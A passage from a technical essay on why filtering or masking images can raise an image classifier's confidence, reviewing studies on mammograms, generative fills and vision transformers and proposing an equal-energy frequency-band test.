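Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue more generally that networks draw boundaries between classes only along directions that help to tell the training classes apart. In an artificial test, each example had 100 numbers. One number separated the two classes, and the other 99 were random noise. After training, a change of 2.5 in the useful direction was typically enough to alter the network's answer. A change limited to noise directions had to be about 12 if it could use all 99, and about 102 if it could use only three.

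The noise explanation requires the network to give noise too much weight, but this network learned to give it very little, despite having ten hidden layers of 500 units each. The task was easy, with 10,000 examples and a feature that separated the classes perfectly. A network trained on few examples with ambiguous features is more likely to rely on noise.

### Mammograms with two kinds of lesion

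Averages over a whole dataset can hide differences in how filtering affects particular cases. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) found such a difference between microcalcifications and soft tissue lesions in mammograms (breast X-rays). Microcalcifications are tiny calcium deposits that appear as white specks, so they consist largely of fine detail. Soft tissue lesions, such as masses, are broader.

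Ten radiologists each read the same 720 exams, with every exam filtered at one of nine strengths, from no filtering to severe. Five networks, trained on unfiltered exams, classified all 720 at every strength. The filter multiplied each frequency by

exp(−D² / (2D₀²))

where D is the frequency and D₀ sets the strength.

The researchers modelled the log-odds that a reader or network calls a breast malignant as a sum of four terms: a baseline for the type of lesion, an adjustment for the individual case, the effect of the filter on that type of lesion, and the reader's own tendency. They call the third term the filter's effect on confidence, meaning confidence in malignancy rather than in whichever class the network predicted. They also measured how well the predictions separated malignant from other cases.

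For microcalcifications, filtering reduced both confidence and the separation between classes, for radiologists and networks. Training new networks on filtered exams helped only slightly, so the main cause was lost information. For soft tissue lesions, filtering reduced both measures for the networks but hardly affected the radiologists. Training new networks on filtered exams greatly reduced the effect on confidence and restored the separation between classes, so the main cause was distribution shift.

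These results suggest how a low-pass filter can raise confidence without removing noise. Filtering made the networks less confident that lesions were malignant. If a network had already classified a lesion as harmless, the same change would raise its confidence in that prediction. With soft tissue lesions, the increase would come mostly from the unfamiliar blur. With microcalcifications, it would come from losing the white specks, which are real evidence of malignancy. Makino and colleagues didn't count such increases, so this is an inference from average effects.

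In a preprint with the same title, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) called the fine detail that networks used for soft tissue lesions "spurious", because radiologists managed without it. But the detail helped the networks separate the classes in new exams, so it wasn't noise. The researchers suggest that the networks relied on the lesions' borders, which fits poorly with another of their results. When they filtered only the area outside the regions that radiologists had marked as suspicious, class separation fell about as much as when they filtered the whole image.

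The study also included few malignant breasts, the cases that matter most, with 62 among the 1,440. Of these, 26 had microcalcifications and about 30 had soft tissue lesions.

### Why a retrained network can't settle the matter alone

The standard objection to all these controls is that retraining changes the network. Carter and colleagues raise it about their own results, noting that a network trained on 5% of the pixels may rely on different features from one trained on whole images. Similar accuracy doesn't rule out such a difference. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made small adversarial changes to 100 CIFAR-10 training images and briefly continued training a ResNet-18. Its test accuracy stayed at 90%, but it then took much larger changes to alter its answers on those 100 images.

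Brief extra training changes a network less than retraining it from scratch does. Even so, a few rounds of training on low-pass images made the DenseNet-121 almost insensitive to high frequencies.

Retraining a network on filtered images distinguishes lost information from distribution shift when performance falls, but it can make a rise in confidence disappear whether noise or distribution shift caused it. Suppose filtering raises an ordinary network's confidence but has no effect on a network trained only on filtered images. The rise could have occurred because filtered images were unfamiliar to the ordinary network, whereas they are familiar to the retrained one. It could equally have occurred because filtering removed noise, which the retrained network does not respond to.

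Training on a mixture of intact and filtered images would be better, because both versions would be familiar and the experimenter could compare them within a single network. Training only on filtered images would make intact images unfamiliar. The networks that Carter and colleagues trained on chosen pixels without augmentation scored only 21% to 42% on whole images. Before interpreting the absence of a rise in confidence, however, the experimenter would have to check that the mixed network still responds to fine detail in intact images.

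### Fills closer to real photographs

Better fills leave the network unchanged. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the confidence that remains after removal as an average over the content that could plausibly have been there:

p(class | kept part) = average over plausible fills of p(class | kept part and fill)

They approximate this with a generative model, a program trained to complete photographs with missing regions.

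One experiment compared six ways of filling randomly masked pixels in 1,000 ImageNet images. Three were standard fills: the average colour, a blur and random colours. The other three used the surrounding pixels. One averaged the kept pixels in a 15 × 15 window, and two used generative models. A ResNet gave the target class a clearly higher probability with the two generative fills than with any of the others. Standard fills therefore lower confidence by more than the lost content alone would, at least for random masks. But some of the generative models' advantage may come from recovered content, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a good model can restore much of what a scattered mask removes.

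The choice of fill matters even more when a program optimises the mask. Chang and colleagues searched for the smallest part of each image that kept the class's log-odds high. When they filled the rest of the image with average colour, blur or random colours, more of the selected area lay outside the object's bounding box than when they used their best generative model. They suspect that the standard fills create artefacts that trigger the network's edge detectors.

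They also ran a test whose images contain no fill at all. They cropped each image to a box around the selected pixels, enlarged the crop, and scored it as

log(share of the image inside the box, or 0.05 if smaller) − log(probability of the class)

A lower score means a more confident prediction from a smaller area. Over 50,000 images, the search scored 0.836 with average colour as the fill, 0.766 with blur, 0.728 with random colours and −0.021 with the best generative model. Since the cropped images contain no fill, the generative model's advantage must come from the pixels the search selected. A search with a crude fill partly selects pixels that work well with that fill. The black surround in the dog example could have influenced its mask in this way, and repeating the search with generated backgrounds would test that.

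A generative model can also add evidence, however. If the surroundings of a dog are removed, the model will tend to fill the gap with whatever usually surrounds dogs in its training photographs. If it replaces a sofa with a lawn, confidence in "dog" may rise both because the sofa is gone and because the lawn supports "dog". Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can be only as good as the generative model. Generating many fills for each image would show how much the result depends on any one fill, but not whether they all favour the same class.

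Even with a perfectly realistic fill, a rise in confidence wouldn't show that the removed part was noise. For example, a network that always gives the correct probability based on the visible pixels might give "dog" a probability of 0.6 with a sofa visible, and an average of 0.8 over all the surroundings the dog might have had. Removing the sofa would raise its confidence even though the sofa was real evidence against "dog". Removing noise would not change its confidence, because its output doesn't depend on noise. A rise that persists with a realistic fill therefore makes distribution shift a less likely cause, but the removed part could still have been either real evidence for another class or noise that the classifier overweighted.

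Comparing a smooth fill with a textured one could help separate the effect of noise from that of distribution shift. Averaging neighbouring pixels gives a fill that matches the surroundings in colour but has little fine detail, while the best generative model in the comparison adds matching texture. If confidence rises with the smooth fill but rises less with the textured one, that would suggest that the loss of fine detail contributes to the rise.

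### Skipping patches inside the network

A vision transformer can avoid the fill altogether. In its attention layers, each patch of the image collects information from the others as a weighted average. The weights come from a softmax over scores s that measure how relevant each patch is. To remove patches, an experimenter gives them zero weight:

weight of patch j = mⱼ × exp(sⱼ) / [sum over all patches i of mᵢ × exp(sᵢ)]

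where m is 1 for a kept patch and 0 for a removed one. The remaining weights still add up to 1, and no colour or texture takes the place of the missing patches. Applied in every layer, this has the same effect on the kept patches as deleting the removed ones, as Jain and colleagues did.

Skipping patches instead of filling them helps show whether the fill caused a rise in confidence. If confidence rises with a black fill but not when the network skips the same patches, the black fill is the likely cause. If it rises in both cases, the lost content is a more likely cause. But a partial set of patches may still differ from what a transformer trained on complete images has seen, and the missing positions can still reveal an object's outline.

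Skipping a patch removes its coarse and fine content together, which is the main limit of using it to test the noise explanation. An experimenter would also have to low-pass filter the same patches and compare the results. If filtering produces most of the rise in confidence that skipping does, the fine detail was probably responsible.

### A direct test of the noise explanation

A direct test would change only the frequency of the removed content while keeping the size of the alteration fixed. That requires bands of equal energy, where energy means squared amplitude. In a typical photograph, the amplitude of a pattern with f stripes across the picture is roughly proportional to 1/f, so its energy is proportional to 1/f². The number of different patterns at about that frequency grows in proportion to f. The total energy between frequencies a and b is therefore proportional to

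∫ f × (1/f²) df = ln(b / a)

In photographs, each doubling of frequency contains about the same energy. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, removing frequencies from 56 to 112 cycles per image width therefore changes the pixel values by about as much in total as removing those from 7 to 14. The higher band contains about 29,600 coefficients and the lower one about 460. Because the distribution of energy varies between photographs, the experimenter would adjust the edges of the lower band for each image to match the energy removed, without using the network's output.

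The test could then proceed as follows:

1. Remove each band from every image, and record the log-odds of the class predicted on the intact image. Count how often they rise and by how much.
2. Double each band instead of removing it.
3. Repeat the removal with other fills, such as a band with the original amplitudes but random phases. This is a form of noise tailored to the image, with the same energy in the same frequencies but no recognisable pattern.
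4. Make ten versions of each image for each band, with different filter strengths, and keep the version with the highest confidence. Selection alone should produce gains for both bands, so only an additional gain for the high band supports the noise explanation.
5. Repeat the measurements on a network trained on a mixture of intact and filtered images.
6. Test the selected versions on a second network that played no part in choosing them.

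Doubling the band helps to separate the effect of its content from the effect of altering the image. Let L be the log-odds on the intact image, L₋ the log-odds with the band removed and L₊ the log-odds with it doubled. Then

effect of losing the content = (L₋ − L₊) / 2

effect of altering the image either way = (L₋ + L₊) / 2 − L

Suppose L is 0 and removal raises it to 0.6. If doubling lowers it to −0.4, the content accounts for 0.5 of the rise and the alteration for 0.1. If doubling raises it to 0.4, the content accounts for 0.1 and the alteration for 0.5. The split is approximate, because a sharpened image may be further from the network's training data than a blurred one.

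| Test | High-frequency noise | Rival evidence | Distribution shift | Chance or selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove high or lower band of equal energy from every image | More rises with the high band | More rises with the band that contains the rival's features | More rises with the version whose unfamiliarity favours the predicted class | Similar numbers of rises |
| Accuracy after the high band is removed, mixed network | Rises if the network overweights the noise | Usually falls, because useful evidence goes too | Hardly changes | Hardly changes |
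| Double the band on images where removal raised confidence | Confidence falls | Confidence falls | Confidence may rise again | Small falls are likely |
| Change the fill | Average rise remains | Average rise remains | Rise changes or disappears | Individual rises come and go |
| Confidence in the mixed network | Rise remains if the network still responds to the noise | Rise remains | Rise mostly disappears | Rises are as common as with other small changes |
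| Test the selected versions on a second network | Rise remains if both networks respond to the same noise | Rise mostly remains | Rise remains only if both respond alike to the alteration | Rise mostly disappears |
| Show the network only the removed content | No consistent class | The rival class | No clear prediction | No consistent class |

The noise and rival-evidence explanations predict similar results in several rows. Accuracy in the mixed network and the response to the removed content distinguish them best.

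Existing studies have run some of the experiments in this table, mostly measuring accuracy. The DenseNet-121 experiment is similar to the one in the accuracy row, although that network was trained only on filtered images. Its accuracy fell by 3 points, which is evidence against the noise explanation. Şirin and colleagues also found little sign of noise in their retraining tests on texture images. The main exception is the learned JPEG layer of Salamah and colleagues, though its gains may have another cause.

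Chang and colleagues compared confidence across fills, but they masked pixels rather than frequency bands. The mammogram study measured confidence after retraining, but only confidence in malignancy. Carter and colleagues tested selected pixels on other networks, where most predictions failed. Kelly and Chockler's washbasin example belongs in the last row, but neither noise nor rival evidence explains its result well. Nobody in these studies doubled a frequency band or matched the energy of the bands.

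Zare and Shamsinejadbabaki came closest to running the blanket test of confidence, but they did not include a lower frequency band for comparison. Adding one and counting how often confidence rises on ImageNet would take only a few passes of an existing network over the 50,000 validation images, with no training.
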